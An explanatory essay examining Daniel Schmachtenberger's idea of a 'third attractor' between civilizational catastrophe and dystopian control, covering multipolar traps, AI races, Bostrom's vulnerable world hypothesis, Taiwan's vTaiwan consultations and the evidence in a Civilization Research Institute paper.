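# Daniel Schmachtenberger's third attractor between catastrophe and dystopian control

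## What are the three attractors, and where did the idea come from?

Daniel Schmachtenberger, a social philosopher who works on catastrophic risk, argues that fast-growing technological power pulls civilization toward one of two bad outcomes. In one, which he calls catastrophe or chaos, dangerous capabilities spread without effective control and cause large-scale breakdown. In the other, which he calls dystopia or oppression, a central power takes control of everything to prevent the breakdown, and people lose their freedom. His "third attractor" is a stable social order that prevents catastrophe without concentrating unchecked power.

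Schmachtenberger is a founding member of the Consilience Project and works on its strategy. The Project is an online publication about what it calls public sensemaking, the ways a society works out what is true and what matters. According to its *About the Project*, the original articles covered the state of shared information in open societies, and later ones were to cover politics, warfare, economic interests and advanced technology. New articles now come out only irregularly. The publisher is the Civilization Research Institute, an American non-profit that researches how to prevent civilizational risks and improve social coordination. The articles carry no bylines, and the institute takes responsibility for them as an organization, so readers cannot tell which ones Schmachtenberger wrote.

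### What an attractor is

The word "attractor" comes from the mathematics of dynamical systems, the study of how things change over time under given rules. An attractor is a state, or a set of states, that a system tends to move toward from many different starting points. The usual picture is a ball on a surface with hills and valleys. A ball released anywhere on the slopes around a valley ends up on the same valley floor. The floor is the attractor, and the slopes are its basin. After a light push, the ball rolls back. To move it to another valley, someone has to push it over the ridge or change the shape of the surface.

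In Schmachtenberger's use of the term, the ball is the condition of civilization, and the slopes are the forces that act on it, such as commercial incentives and military competition. By calling catastrophe and dystopia attractors, he claims that these forces, left unchecked, carry many different societies to one or the other, whatever their people intend.

An attractor differs from a forecast, which gives a probability or a date. Someone can know where the valleys lie without knowing how fast the ball is rolling, or whether anyone will stop it on the way down. An attractor also differs from an ideal. An excellent form of society is an attractor only if existing forces would move people toward it and keep them there. So Schmachtenberger has to describe better institutions and also explain why people with ordinary motives, under competitive pressure, would adopt and keep them, or how somebody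 could change the incentives until they did.

An attractor can also be a cycle, or a bounded region in which a system keeps moving without ever settling, so a society that never stopped changing could still qualify. Schmachtenberger seems to want this kind. When the hosts of Future Thinkers' *Phase Shifting Humanity* asked him about the ultimate system for humanity to adopt, he declined the question and spoke instead of a "protopian process", in which a society keeps improving without ever reaching a perfected form.

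Schmachtenberger uses the word "attractor" by analogy, and rather freely. He offers no formal model, which would name the quantities that describe a society, state the rules by which they change, and derive the attractors from those rules. In his conversation with the podcaster Jim Rutt, The Jim Rutt Show's *EP7 Daniel Schmachtenberger and the Evolution of Technology* (2019), he speaks several times of a "strange attractor" (The Jim Rutt Show, *Transcript of Episode 7*). In mathematics, this is a special kind of attractor, a bounded set of states with a fractal structure, on which two nearly identical starting points typically soon drift apart. Rutt uses the term in that sense to show that even simple systems can be unpredictable. Schmachtenberger applies it to the slide of every party into breaking an agreement, which is closer to an ordinary equilibrium. He also applies it to the appeal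 of high office for people who want power, where "attractor" means little more than something attractive.

An analogy can be sound without the mathematics, but this one cannot show that there are exactly two bad valleys, that a third valley exists, or even that both bad outcomes would last. Schmachtenberger himself doubted the last point in 2019, when he predicted to Rutt that a Chinese-style surveillance state would eventually collapse because such tight control stifles the innovation a society needs to keep up with a changing environment. If he was right, that kind of dystopia is a temporary stage before collapse rather than an attractor.

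### From a fork to a third valley

The argument is older than its name, and at first it had only two outcomes. In August 2019 Schmachtenberger told Rutt about a "hard fork hypothesis", that civilization will either destroy itself or become radically different from every civilization before it. This version already contained most of the later scheme. He expected that small groups would soon be able to acquire catastrophic weapons, through genetic engineering or drones for example, and that this would put them beyond the reach of the law unless a state watched everyone closely enough to stop them. He also imagined a small number of people building a new kind of society that would become a "new attractor basin", because outsiders would see that life was better there and copy it. He did not yet count the surveillance state as a separate outcome, perhaps because he thought it would fail too.

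Others in his circle were looking for the same thing under the name "Game B". Rutt, Jordan Greenhall and some friends had used the term for a society that would run without the rivalry of the present one, "Game A". By Rutt's account, their effort failed because nobody could find a believable path from one to the other. The mathematician Eric Weinstein later interviewed Schmachtenberger for the podcast *The Portal*. The episode notes, The Portal Wiki's *On Avoiding Apocalypses* (2020), presented Schmachtenberger as a leader of the Game B subculture and described its bet as a "second evolutionary stable strategy" for living together. In biology, such a strategy is a way of behaving that no rare alternative can displace once nearly everyone follows it. The term is more precise than "attractor" in one respect, because it makes explicit that a cooperative society would have to withstand the few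 who try to profit by not cooperating.

In June 2021 Schmachtenberger described the two bad outcomes twice within two weeks, in different terms. In *Steering Civilization Away from Self-Destruction*, a Lex Fridman Podcast episode released on 14 June, he said that authoritarian states were deliberately using digital technology to become more effective authoritarian states, while democracies were leaving the technology to corporations, which were growing stronger at the expense of the state. He called this "tech feudalism". The two attractors were feudal companies and authoritarian governments, both forms of concentrated power. Breakdown came up elsewhere in the conversation, but not as one of the two attractors.

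Eleven days later, Schmachtenberger presented the version that people now associate with him, in a conversation with Tristan Harris, a critic of the technology industry. The summary of Your Undivided Attention's *A Problem Well-Stated Is Half-Solved with Daniel Schmachtenberger* (2021) names the two attractors as oppression and chaos. Its examples are China's digital authoritarianism, in which the state uses its power to limit what citizens can do, and regulatory failure in the West, where the state often fails to check the market. The summary then calls for a third attractor, provided by an educated public, that would manage global risk without falling into either.

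The same Western companies thus appear as feudal lords in one interview and as a symptom of chaos in the other, which leaves open whether a weakly regulated technology industry leads toward breakdown or toward a second kind of domination. The summary is also inconsistent about what an attractor is, defining the two bad ones as states toward which the world is gravitating but the third as a "force".

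The podcast placed this choice in the context of the decline of the order that the victors built after 1945. On Schmachtenberger's account, a society could collapse without taking the others with it until the atomic bomb was invented. The superpowers responded with arrangements that he collectively calls Bretton Woods, after the 1944 conference on the world's monetary system: the monetary agreements, the United Nations, and mutually assured destruction, under which neither side dares to attack because both would perish. He thinks these arrangements no longer fit the danger, because more countries have nuclear weapons, non-state groups can obtain catastrophic weapons, and the economy is pressing against the planet's ecological limits. A year later, in Homegrown Humans' *Existential Risk*, he said that people who run governments, universities and large businesses had become much more willing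 to ask whether liberal democracy was still viable. He attributed this to the Trump election, the pandemic and the attack on the US Capitol, among other shocks.

The phrase appeared in a title in August 2022, when the interview channel Rebel Wisdom released two long conversations with Schmachtenberger, on the 16th and the 23rd. The description of Rebel Wisdom's *In Search of the Third Attractor Part 2* (2022) presents the two attractors in what became their standard form, a chaotic breakdown or an oppressive system of control. It adds that the control develops "in response", so it treats the first outcome as a cause of the second. It also defines attractors as two of the most likely outcomes, which makes an attractor sound like a forecast. The title accurately describes the conversations as a search. In the chapter list for Rebel Wisdom's *In Search of the Third Attractor*, the chapter on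 the two attractors takes up less than three minutes of about four and a half hours. Much of the rest covers particular risks and the incentives behind them. No chapter is named after the third attractor, though some are about new governance systems, collective intelligence and education.

Others then took up the phrase. Manifest Nirvana, a website that collects material on the subject, lists a June 2023 Wikiversity page with a research agenda for a "third attractor" future. What Is Emerging's *Co-Creating the Third Attractor* (2025) credits Schmachtenberger with putting the term into circulation and places it among many similar visions, including Game B and "metamodern society". The image of valleys comes partly from readers such as Benjamin Life, whose *Daniel Schmachtenberger on the Three Civilizational Attractors and the Metacrisis* sets out the whole scheme as two "failure valleys" and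 a third basin. The Civilization Research Institute still pairs the two dangers in its own writing, and its paper *Reality Check*, dated 30 January 2025, warns of "catastrophic risks and control dystopias".

### The metacrisis and its three causes

The two attractors are based on a wider diagnosis called the metacrisis. The Consilience Project uses this word for the interconnected problems of a fragile global civilization, from geopolitical instability to ecological damage, and the shared dynamics that cause them.

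Problems interact, and a narrow solution to one can make another worse. Your Undivided Attention gives the example of a campaign against elephant poaching that does nothing about hunger, and so pushes the poachers toward animals that are even more endangered. The larger claim is that the main global risks share underlying causes, so dealing with them one at a time would only let new ones emerge. Hunger may explain poaching, but it does not follow that any single cause, or any three, lies behind nuclear war, climate change and engineered pandemics alike.

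Schmachtenberger calls the underlying causes generator functions, and in the 2021 podcast he named three. The first is rivalrous dynamics, in which one party gets ahead at the expense of others or of something they share, as in an arms race or the overfishing of a common sea. The second, the "subsuming of our substrate", is society's consumption of what it depends on, which for him includes people's attention as well as the biosphere. Two years earlier, he had explained to Rutt that a forest grows back after a fire and a cut in the skin heals, but a laptop or a house does not repair itself. He said people keep turning things that repair themselves into things that cannot, and then run more and more activity through the result. The third is exponential technology, whose improvements speed up further improvement. Any civilization that fails to address all three, he says, will inexorably destroy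 itself.

The 2019 version of the list combined rivalry and exponential technology into one generator function. An asymmetry held the place that technology has now: breaking things is much easier than building them. Schmachtenberger linked this to invention, because designing a new tool takes far less work than finding out whether it will do harm in the long run. That is how the plough could relieve local famines but eventually cause desertification.

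He also told Rutt that one could prove that the three generator functions account for every catastrophic risk, but that the proof would take longer than they had. He presumably means only the risks that people create, because the claim is false for asteroid impacts, which neither rivalry nor technology causes. Even for the risks people create, his argument depends heavily on the set being complete, since a civilization that dealt with all three causes could still destroy itself if there were a fourth. Without the proof, the generator functions are best treated as a useful way of sorting risks, and not yet as an explanation of all of them.

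### A theory that exists mostly as talk

Schmachtenberger has set out most of this theory in long interviews. *Steering Civilization Away from Self-Destruction* runs to four hours and 22 minutes, and the conversation with Weinstein to more than three and a half hours. His discussion of AI on The Great Simplification, a podcast about energy and the economy, followed five earlier instalments with the same host, and its transcript fills 83 pages. The written record is rough. Neither Rutt's show nor Schmachtenberger revised the 2019 transcript, and software produced the 2024 transcript for The Great Simplification, which nobody had fully proofread. Even the pairing of China with oppression and the West with chaos comes from the podcast's own list of takeaways, which also describes the post-war settlement as what he "might call" the Bretton Woods order.

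This makes him hard to pin down. His definitions shift with the question, and he tends to put off the proof or the blueprint to a longer conversation. A critic who refutes one version may find a slightly different one in the next interview. But it would be unfair to hold him to every phrase from four hours of unscripted speech, so it is safer to judge him on what he repeats. From 2019 to 2022 he kept saying that the same technology strengthens both those who could wreck a society and those who would control it, and that existing markets and states cannot manage that power. He has been much less consistent about which two outcomes are the bad ones and which three causes lie behind them.

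## Why would escaping one bad outcome lead to the other?

Schmachtenberger thinks that trying to escape either anarchy or tyranny leads to the other. He explains this most clearly in *Artificial Intelligence and the Superorganism* (2023), a conversation with Nate Hagens on Hagens's show, The Great Simplification. As long as several groups compete and none can control the rest, Schmachtenberger says, they stay in a race that harms everyone. If one group takes over, the race ends, but then there is "a central point of failure, capture, and corruption" with no checks on it.

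He does not number his premises, but the argument has roughly five:

1. As technology advances, more people gain the power to cause mass destruction.
2. Competition stops any one developer or state from holding back, because its rivals would go ahead anyway.
3. The remaining risk creates a demand for surveillance and central enforcement.
4. An enforcer strong enough to control everyone holds power that nobody can check.
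5. Loosening the control brings the original danger back.

If all five are true, a society with today's institutions can swap one danger for the other but cannot escape both.

### Why nobody holds back

The second premise describes a multipolar trap, in which each competitor does what is best for itself and all end up worse off. For example, two AI developers, A and B, can each race ahead or hold back to make their systems safer. The payoffs in this table are illustrative, and higher numbers are better.

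| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A races** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by holding back and 1 by racing. Racing is better for A either way, and the same goes for B. So both race and get 1 each, although they would have gotten 3 each if both had held back. This can happen even if neither is reckless or malicious.

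A promise to hold back changes nothing by itself, because each developer still gains by breaking it, but a penalty can change the outcome. Suppose racing carries a fine of 2. If the rival holds back, racing now brings 2 and holding back brings 3. If the rival races, racing brings −1 and holding back brings 0. Both developers now do better by holding back, but only if somebody can detect racing and is strong enough to collect the fine. Competition therefore creates a demand for an enforcer. Schmachtenberger's example is a state that protects its national forests, which works because the state has more force than the logging companies. Nobody has such power over the states themselves, and each has to wonder whether the others are secretly breaking their agreements.

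Fear can sometimes serve the same purpose as the fine. Under mutually assured destruction, Schmachtenberger says, "winning equals losing". In the table, this would cut the payoff for racing alone from 4 to, say, 2. A developer would then do best to hold back if its rival holds back, but still to race if its rival races. Two developers who trusted each other could stay out of the race, provided both believed that winning it would be ruinous. Schmachtenberger thinks this belief is missing in AI, because the people who try to build a general AI tend to be those who expect it to solve everything rather than kill everyone.

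He uses the plough to illustrate the pressure on those who refuse to compete. Some early cultures, in his telling, hunted buffalo but believed in the animal's spirit, and so would not castrate one, harness it and whip it across a field all day. Their neighbours ploughed with buffalo, got a large surplus of food, grew in number faster and survived bad seasons better. In any conflict, the people without ploughs lost. He says a technology that gives such an advantage becomes "obligate", a word biologists use for something an organism cannot live without.

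Schmachtenberger presents this as a thought experiment and says it didn't happen exactly this way anywhere. The pressure also depends on the technology giving a competitive advantage and on the groups meeting as rivals. Where a whole community accepts the same limit, its members can hold back without falling behind. He gives the Sabbath as an example. Without a compulsory day of rest, some people would work seven days a week and get ahead, until everyone else had to do the same. A severe law against Sabbath work protects them all. The example also counts slightly against his argument, since a community can enforce a day of rest without a central authority that watches everyone.

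### Why he thinks AI makes it worse

Officials call a technology "dual use" if it has both civilian and military applications. Schmachtenberger calls AI "omni use" because it can help with drones, bioengineering, propaganda and the design of better chips for more AI, whereas a nuclear weapon does not make its owner any better at bioengineering. Software that searches for new medicines can also search for chemical weapons, and software that makes supply chains efficient can help a terrorist find where to break them. Developers may have one good purpose in mind, but they also make every other use easier for everyone else. Until now, he says, people who wanted to commit mass murder have often been in no state to master a difficult technology or organize a team. An AI that did the technical work would remove much of that protection.

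AI also adds layers to the trap. A company that plays down the risks reaches the market first and can spend its early revenue on lobbying, while one that studies the risks and decides not to build has no product and little influence. Governments hesitate to regulate because they want the economic growth and fear that China would not follow. Schmachtenberger gives the example of OpenAI. Its founders were worried about safety and about Google DeepMind's lead, but the company ended up in a commercial race. He overstates Microsoft's role by calling OpenAI its wholly owned subsidiary; Microsoft was a major investor but never owned the whole company. People from OpenAI then founded Anthropic to put safety first, but it took $300 million from Google and, in his view, ended up in much the same position.

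Schmachtenberger counts an autonomous AI with goals of its own as one risk among many. He says AI that does what people ask is an "accelerant" of all the others. For example, if AI makes mining cheaper, deposits that were not worth digging up could become profitable, and the total damage could grow. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, after the nineteenth-century economist who noticed that more efficient steam engines led to more coal use. By Hagens's figures, energy efficiency has risen 36% since 1990 while energy use has risen 63%.

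In the 2023 conversation, Schmachtenberger argues that solving this environmental problem could lead to dystopia. AI might track all the damage that markets ignore and plan the economy accordingly, but he says a centralized AI system would then run the world. This controller is an economic planner, whereas in 2019 he was thinking of a state that watches everyone to stop terrorists. Both versions share the fourth premise, that the controller would be beyond anyone's control, and AI makes this premise more plausible too. Rulers have always needed soldiers and officials, who can refuse an order or tell the public about it. *Liberty by Design* points out that a fully automated institution would lack these restraints.

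### How much control would be enough?

A small calculation shows why a society might keep tightening its controls. The example is an illustration, not one of Schmachtenberger's. Suppose that 1,000 actors could each cause a disaster, and that each has a 0.1% chance of doing so in any given year. The chance of at least one disaster in a year is

1 − (0.999)^1000 ≈ 63%.

Now suppose that the state monitors all of them and stops 99% of attempts. Each actor's yearly chance falls to 0.001%, and the total yearly risk falls to about 1%. Over 50 years, the risk is still about 39%. To get the 50-year figure down to 1%, the state would have to stop about 99.98% of attempts. So even after a very successful surveillance programme, officials would have a serious argument for more surveillance.

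The calculation assumes the actors behave independently. If they instead all attempted a disaster in the same rare years, perhaps in response to the same war or ideology, the yearly risk without monitoring would be only 0.1%. But monitoring would hardly reduce it, because about ten of the thousand attempts would still get through.

It also assumes that the danger stays constant. If the number of capable actors doubled every decade, the same monitoring would leave a 50-year risk of about 99%. If defences improved enough to cut the yearly risk by a tenth each year, the total risk would stay below 10% over any length of time. The pressure for ever tighter control therefore depends on how fast defence improves compared with attack, which none of the five premises covers.

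### Bostrom's remedy is Schmachtenberger's second danger

The philosopher Nick Bostrom starts from a similar danger but draws a different lesson. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), he compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or grey, meaning both helpful and harmful. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. As an example, Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, some metal and a battery.

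His hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, the devastation of civilization will at some point become extremely likely unless humanity leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from doing something highly illegal, and the world cannot reliably make states cooperate when vital interests are at stake. People's motives also vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves. By devastation he means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a drop in world economic output of more than half that lasts over a decade.

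Bostrom doubts that halting technology or changing people's motives would do much, so he turns to policing and global governance. In his most extreme example, the "High-tech Panopticon", everyone wears a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones. AI monitors the recordings and flags anything suspicious to an officer, who can send a drone or the police. He estimates that the system would cost $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output. He also expects people to demand such measures once the danger is obvious, and thinks that after the loss of a few great cities they might support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter.

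Schmachtenberger would call this dystopia and Bostrom calls it stabilization, but they disagree less than those terms imply. Bostrom warns that such a system could protect despots from rebellion, and that a world government captured by a bad ideology might never allow alternatives. Even a system kept on standby for emergencies would be "turnkey totalitarianism", which a later ruler could switch on. He still sees a case for building one in advance, because a dangerous discovery might leave only hours or days to react. But he does not claim that his hypothesis is true, or that the benefits of such control outweigh its dangers.

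Bostrom is more careful than Schmachtenberger about which danger calls for which kind of control. Close surveillance makes sense against individuals who could each kill millions. It helps much less against an arms race between states and may make one worse, since the bloodiest wars have depended on governments that were very good at taxing and conscripting their people. Climate change calls for a way to make every country do its part, but not for constant surveillance, because emissions build up slowly and a government can hold polluters to account afterwards. So the third premise is strongest for weapons of mass destruction in private hands. The 2023 argument from environmental damage to an AI that runs the world leaves out milder remedies.

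The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, questions the first premise. He doubts that technology is making it steadily easier for small groups to cause mass destruction, and warns against relying too much on governance. Bostrom's best answer is that his argument needs no steady trend, because a single black ball would be enough. He thinks we were lucky that nuclear weapons turned out to be hard to make. This answer supports the first premise as a possibility that governments should take seriously, but it does not establish the general tendency that Schmachtenberger describes.

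The philosopher Toby Ord is stricter about what counts as a final outcome. *The precipice* (Ord, 2020) divides the ways humanity could permanently lose its potential into extinction, unrecoverable collapse and unrecoverable dystopia. After an unrecoverable collapse, people survive without civilization. In an unrecoverable dystopia, civilization survives but is permanently stuck in a terrible form.

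Schmachtenberger's two attractors are much broader. A breakdown from which people recovered within a century could count as catastrophe for him but not for Ord, and a strong enough push can move a society out of an attractor. Whether each outcome is permanent matters to anyone choosing between the two dangers. If people could eventually overthrow a dystopia but could never undo a collapse, it might be reasonable to accept some risk of tyranny to prevent the collapse. If both were permanent, the choice would be much harder. The picture of two valleys doesn't help with this choice because it doesn't show how hard each one would be to escape.

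### Are there only two ways to go wrong?

A society might also muddle through with a fair amount of freedom, patchy controls and a lasting risk of catastrophe, roughly as the world has lived with nuclear weapons. Schmachtenberger's best reply is that this cannot last, because a yearly risk of 1% adds up to about 95% over 300 years. But a dystopia with a 1% chance of falling each year would probably be gone within 300 years too. Accumulated risk is therefore a reason to think muddling through is dangerous, but not that history must end in catastrophe or dystopia.

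Dystopia does not need a dictator. The entry on dystopia at the EA Forum, an effective altruism discussion site, distinguishes dystopias that some people force on others from those that nobody wants. Its example, from the writer Scott Alexander, is an imaginary society where everyone must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day, and everyone must unite to kill anyone who breaks either rule. Every citizen hates the system but obeys for fear of the others. This is a multipolar trap that has become a stable form of oppression with nobody in charge. If Schmachtenberger widened his definition of dystopia to include it, competition could lead directly to dystopia without an enforcer.

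The two outcomes can also arrive together. Keep The Future Human, an essay on the dangers of advanced AI, warns of both an arms race in AI weapons and surveillance of every individual. Several surveillance states could each control their own citizens while racing one another towards war. Schmachtenberger says that competing groups stay in the trap until one of them has total power, which answers this objection to the second premise. But the idea of a trade between freedom and safety still fails, because people could give up their freedom to a national government and be no safer from other governments.

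### Does control have to reach everyone?

The fourth premise is plausible for a system that watches everyone all the time, but much less so for an inspector who can only enter certain laboratories. Governments have kept nuclear weapons out of private hands without watching everyone, largely because a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce. Bostrom suggests similar measures for biology. A few closely watched companies could make DNA to order, with no machines sold for making it at home, and laboratories could run background checks on their staff.

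He also gives the best reply to this objection. Narrow controls protect only against dangers that somebody has foreseen, and they fail when the ingredients are widely available, like the glass and batteries in his example. Schmachtenberger can add that AI is useful for almost everything, so a rule for one application doesn't restrict the others.

Even broad surveillance might be subject to checks. Bostrom describes a system that can operate only with permission from several independent parties and shows each official only the information they need. He thinks there may be no fundamental barrier to building it, but does not know how likely anyone is to succeed. A ruler who controlled all the parties could still use it against the public. The fourth premise is therefore a reasonable warning about general surveillance, but Schmachtenberger has not shown that every enforcer must escape control.

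The fifth premise also depends on whether researchers find a defence while the controls are in place. If they develop vaccines or better detection, a government can later relax the controls without bringing back the full danger. Otherwise, relaxing them would be as dangerous as Schmachtenberger says.

The case for general surveillance to prevent AI-assisted attacks depends largely on what physical materials an attacker would still need. Somebody who wants to start an epidemic needs biological material as well as advice, and a few DNA suppliers are much easier to watch than everyone with a computer. An attack carried out entirely with software has no such bottleneck, so the case for general surveillance is harder to dismiss.

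## What would the third attractor consist of, and could it last?

To count as a third attractor, a social order has to coordinate people well enough to prevent catastrophe by stopping arms races and keeping the most destructive capabilities away from anyone who would use them. To prevent dystopia, the people who do the coordinating must answer to others who can restrain or remove them. The word "attractor" also implies that the order must survive competition from groups that reject it.

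Meeting all three requirements together is much harder than meeting any one alone. A world police state might stop arms races, and a small democracy can hold its rulers to account. But a society that gives up a dangerous technology also gives up the advantage it brings, and in Schmachtenberger's story of the plough, the people who gave it up lost to their neighbours.

### An educated public instead of a good ruler

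Schmachtenberger rejects the shortcut of putting a wise and well-meaning ruler in charge. A section of nearly nine minutes in his second 2022 conversation with Rebel Wisdom is titled "Benevolent Dictatorship Doesn't Work". Even a good ruler would be the single point of failure that he warned Hagens about the following year. In *Reality Check*, the Civilization Research Institute adds that the people who win contests for power disproportionately have "dark triad" traits (narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy). Even if the first ruler were good, the next would come to power through the same contests.

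Schmachtenberger said in 2021 that the third attractor must be the people, "comprehensively educated and enabled by humane technology", according to the summary by Your Undivided Attention. Humane technology is Harris's term for products that serve their users' interests rather than compete for their attention.

The fullest written version of this remedy is The Consilience Project's *Democracy and the Epistemic Commons* (2021). P2P Foundation Wiki's *Epistemic Commons* credits the unsigned text to Schmachtenberger. The "epistemic commons" consists of the norms, processes and institutions that a public trusts to establish what is true. An absolute monarchy can function if the monarch and a few advisers are well informed, but in a democracy the whole public needs reliable information and the ability to reason about it, because voters choose the leaders and judge the results.

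The essay also explains how knowledge protects freedom. Power makes it easier to get more power, and constitutional checks slow this down but can fail. A minority can capture elected offices if most citizens lose interest, rich litigants can use the courts to punish their opponents, and officials may favour the companies they hope to work for later. The last safeguard is a public that notices and objects. The essay cites democracies that lacked such a public and soon failed or stopped working well, including the Weimar Republic, the Second Spanish Republic and post-invasion Iraq. These examples are weak evidence because war, economic crisis or foreign occupation could also explain the failures.

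To repair the commons, the essay calls for a cultural movement that values good reasoning and open dialogue. The movement would rebuild the press, universities and other institutions, or create new ones. This mainly addresses the second requirement. The essay is about American democracy and does not explain how well-informed Americans would stop an arms race with China. They might even support one if they had good reason to think China was cheating.

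Schmachtenberger seems to see the difficulty. *Metacrisis: an Overview*, by Jonah Wilberg, describes a debate about the psychological causes of the metacrisis in which Schmachtenberger doubted that education for wisdom could work at scale while competition worked against it. So he also wants to change the incentives, for instance by making companies pay for the damage they do, and to improve how large groups make decisions. Wilberg notes in *Metacrisis as a framework for AI governance* that, for group decisions, he points to alternative voting systems, AI tools and Taiwan.

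### What Taiwan did about Uber

Taiwan's best-known experiment is vTaiwan, an open consultation process in which citizens and officials look for rough consensus on national laws on digital matters. It came from g0v, a network of civic-minded programmers. The first test, in August 2015, was about how to regulate Uber, according to the Computational Democracy Project, which develops the Polis software that vTaiwan uses.

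In Polis, participants read each other's short statements and vote to agree, disagree or pass. They can add their own statements but cannot reply to anyone else's. *How has the discussion on Uber evolved in vTaiwan?*, a page of notes on the process, credits the ban on replies with keeping out personal attacks. The software places people who vote alike close together on a map, divides them into groups, and looks for statements that every group supports. The organizers explained on vTaiwan's original consultation page, *UberX 自用車載客* (roughly, "UberX: private cars carrying passengers"), that they were not counting how many people held each opinion, and that many people with the same opinion would appear as a single point.

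Suppose that 900 participants belong to one group and 100 to another. These numbers are only an illustration.

| Statement | Support in the large group | Support in the small group | Support overall | Product of the two groups' support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 95% | 10% | 86.5% | 0.095 |
| Y | 75% | 75% | 75% | 0.56 |

A majority vote would favour X, but Polis now scores consensus roughly by multiplying the groups' levels of support, which puts Y far ahead. People who want their statement to score well therefore have a reason to write something their opponents can accept.

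About 3,000 people took part in the Uber consultation over four weeks, according to Shareable's *Open-data Hactivists Help Taipei Craft Regulatory Response to Uber*. Audrey Tang, a programmer who helped run it and later became Taiwan's digital minister, recalled that both Uber drivers and traditional taxi drivers joined in. The points participants agreed on helped set the agenda for a public meeting, streamed live on 27 August.

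The notes on vTaiwan describe the process as binding. But the government promised only to act on each point of consensus or explain why it could not yet, so an official could refuse every proposal without breaking that promise.

The consultation did not end the dispute. By December 2016 the authorities had fined Uber NT$66.05 million for 465 violations, Fortune (2016) reported. The fines averaged about NT$142,000, close to the upper limit of NT$150,000, and Uber was still operating. The legislature then raised the limit to NT$25 million, more than 160 times the old one. The transport ministry wanted Uber to accept regulation, pay tax and pay for insurance, according to the Taipei Times (2016). An editorial in the Taipei Times (2019) called the penalty the harshest in the world and said politicians had a strong motive to court taxi drivers' votes. The ministry then proposed that Uber become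 a taxi dispatcher, and Uber replied in *Service Continues* that it had no plans to do so.

The heavier fines need not contradict what participants wanted, since a rule about insurance or tax still needs enforcement. But the case shows that agreement can achieve little without enforcement. Polis helped people with opposed interests find common ground, although 3,000 volunteers may not represent a country of 23 million. The pressure on Uber came from a state that could raise fines high enough to matter to the company. No legislature can fine the United States or China in this way, and a government that rejects the process can stay away.

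### Is there any precedent?

The Civilization Research Institute's *Reality Check* is much gloomier than the 2021 essay. It finds no historical precedent for any strategy that could deliver the change now needed, and argues that the usual ways of solving problems tend to create worse ones. It includes public education and the Enlightenment among the celebrated successes it considers inadequate. This is awkward for Schmachtenberger, whose remedy in 2021 was education and a new cultural enlightenment.

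The institute does acknowledge a few successes, including the campaign against Guinea worm disease, which relied on water filters, hygiene and education. It thinks such problems are easier to solve because solving them does not threaten large profits or restrict powerful people. It also warns that reforms can fade. In 1975 a US Senate investigation, the Church Committee, exposed abuses by the CIA and led to new limits on the agency, but the institute says almost all of those limits have since gone. If so, a third attractor would need a way to renew its checks on power as well as create them.

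Harris is more hopeful. In the TED talk *The Narrow Path*, Harris (2025) gives three examples of countries stopping something that had looked inevitable: the nuclear test ban, limits on human germline editing (genetic changes that children inherit) and the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer.

The germline example is the weakest. The United States and China each restrict germline editing under their own rules, with no treaty between them, and in 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited. The nuclear test ban is a stronger example, but it is incomplete. The 1963 treaty allowed underground tests, and a 1996 treaty against all nuclear explosions has never entered into force. Even so, countries that distrusted each other gave up a military activity and built a network to detect cheating.

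The Montreal Protocol is the best of the three, and the institute discusses it too. DuPont, the main maker of the ozone-destroying chemicals called CFCs, resisted a transition for years and accepted one only after it had patented substitutes. The first substitutes still did some damage to the ozone layer, and the next generation, called HFCs, warm the climate. The institute treats this as a typical case of vested interests getting their way. But the ozone layer is now recovering, and in 2016 the parties agreed to phase down HFCs under the same treaty. They had noticed a harmful side effect of their own solution and acted on it, which the institute says rarely happens.

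Harris concedes that AI is much harder, and the institute's own figures suggest why. CFCs brought in only about 2% of DuPont's revenue, whereas a company that sells nothing but AI would be giving up its whole business. These agreements show that competitors can sometimes hold back, but they are not a model for holding back a technology that rivals consider essential.

### Two of the paper's claims

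Some of the evidence in *Reality Check* is weaker than it looks. The institute claims that the world's nuclear arsenal is thousands of times deadlier than at the beginning of the Cold War, but that depends on the starting date. Its endnote counts 304 American and Soviet weapons in 1950, or about 3 megatons if each had a yield of ten kilotons. It puts the American arsenal in 2024 at more than 580 megatons, about 190 times as much. Adding a Russian arsenal of similar size would raise that to only about 380 times. But the endnote also dates the start of the Cold War to 1947, when the United States had only about a dozen bombs, and "thousands" is reasonable from that baseline.

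Neither date helps much in judging disarmament, because the deepest cuts came later. The world had more than 70,000 nuclear warheads in the mid-1980s and 12,187 at the start of 2026, according to L'Orient Today's *Monitor sees concerning rise in deployed nuclear weapons* (2026). That is a fall of about 83%. The count is only a rough guide because warheads vary substantially in destructive power, according to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of nuclear warhead stockpiles* (2026).

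Disarmament achieved a great deal, but it may now be reversing. The recent trend is closer to the institute's view. The number of warheads available for use rose by 141 in a year, to 9,745. The world total is still falling only because the United States and Russia are dismantling retired warheads, according to SIPRI, a Stockholm organization that studies arms and conflict. SIPRI expects that new warheads will soon be added faster than retired ones are dismantled.

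The other claim, about farming, is that the world uses more "gigatons" of pesticides and synthetic fertilizers each year, with minor exceptions. The institute's endnotes give 3.5 million tons of pesticide in 2021 and a forecast of 195.4 million tons of fertilizer for 2023–24, or about 0.2 gigatons together. Another endnote says nitrogen fertilizer use rose by 85 gigatons a year, more than 400 times the forecast for all fertilizer. The amounts are wrong, probably because the institute mistook teragrams (millions of tons) for gigatons, but the upward trend is real. Pesticide use has doubled since 1990.

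These errors do not refute the main argument. The choice of examples is a bigger problem. The institute acknowledges that many charts show improvement and that it picked its cases to illustrate a general assessment. A list of failures chosen in this way cannot show how often large efforts succeed.

### A list of requirements without a mechanism

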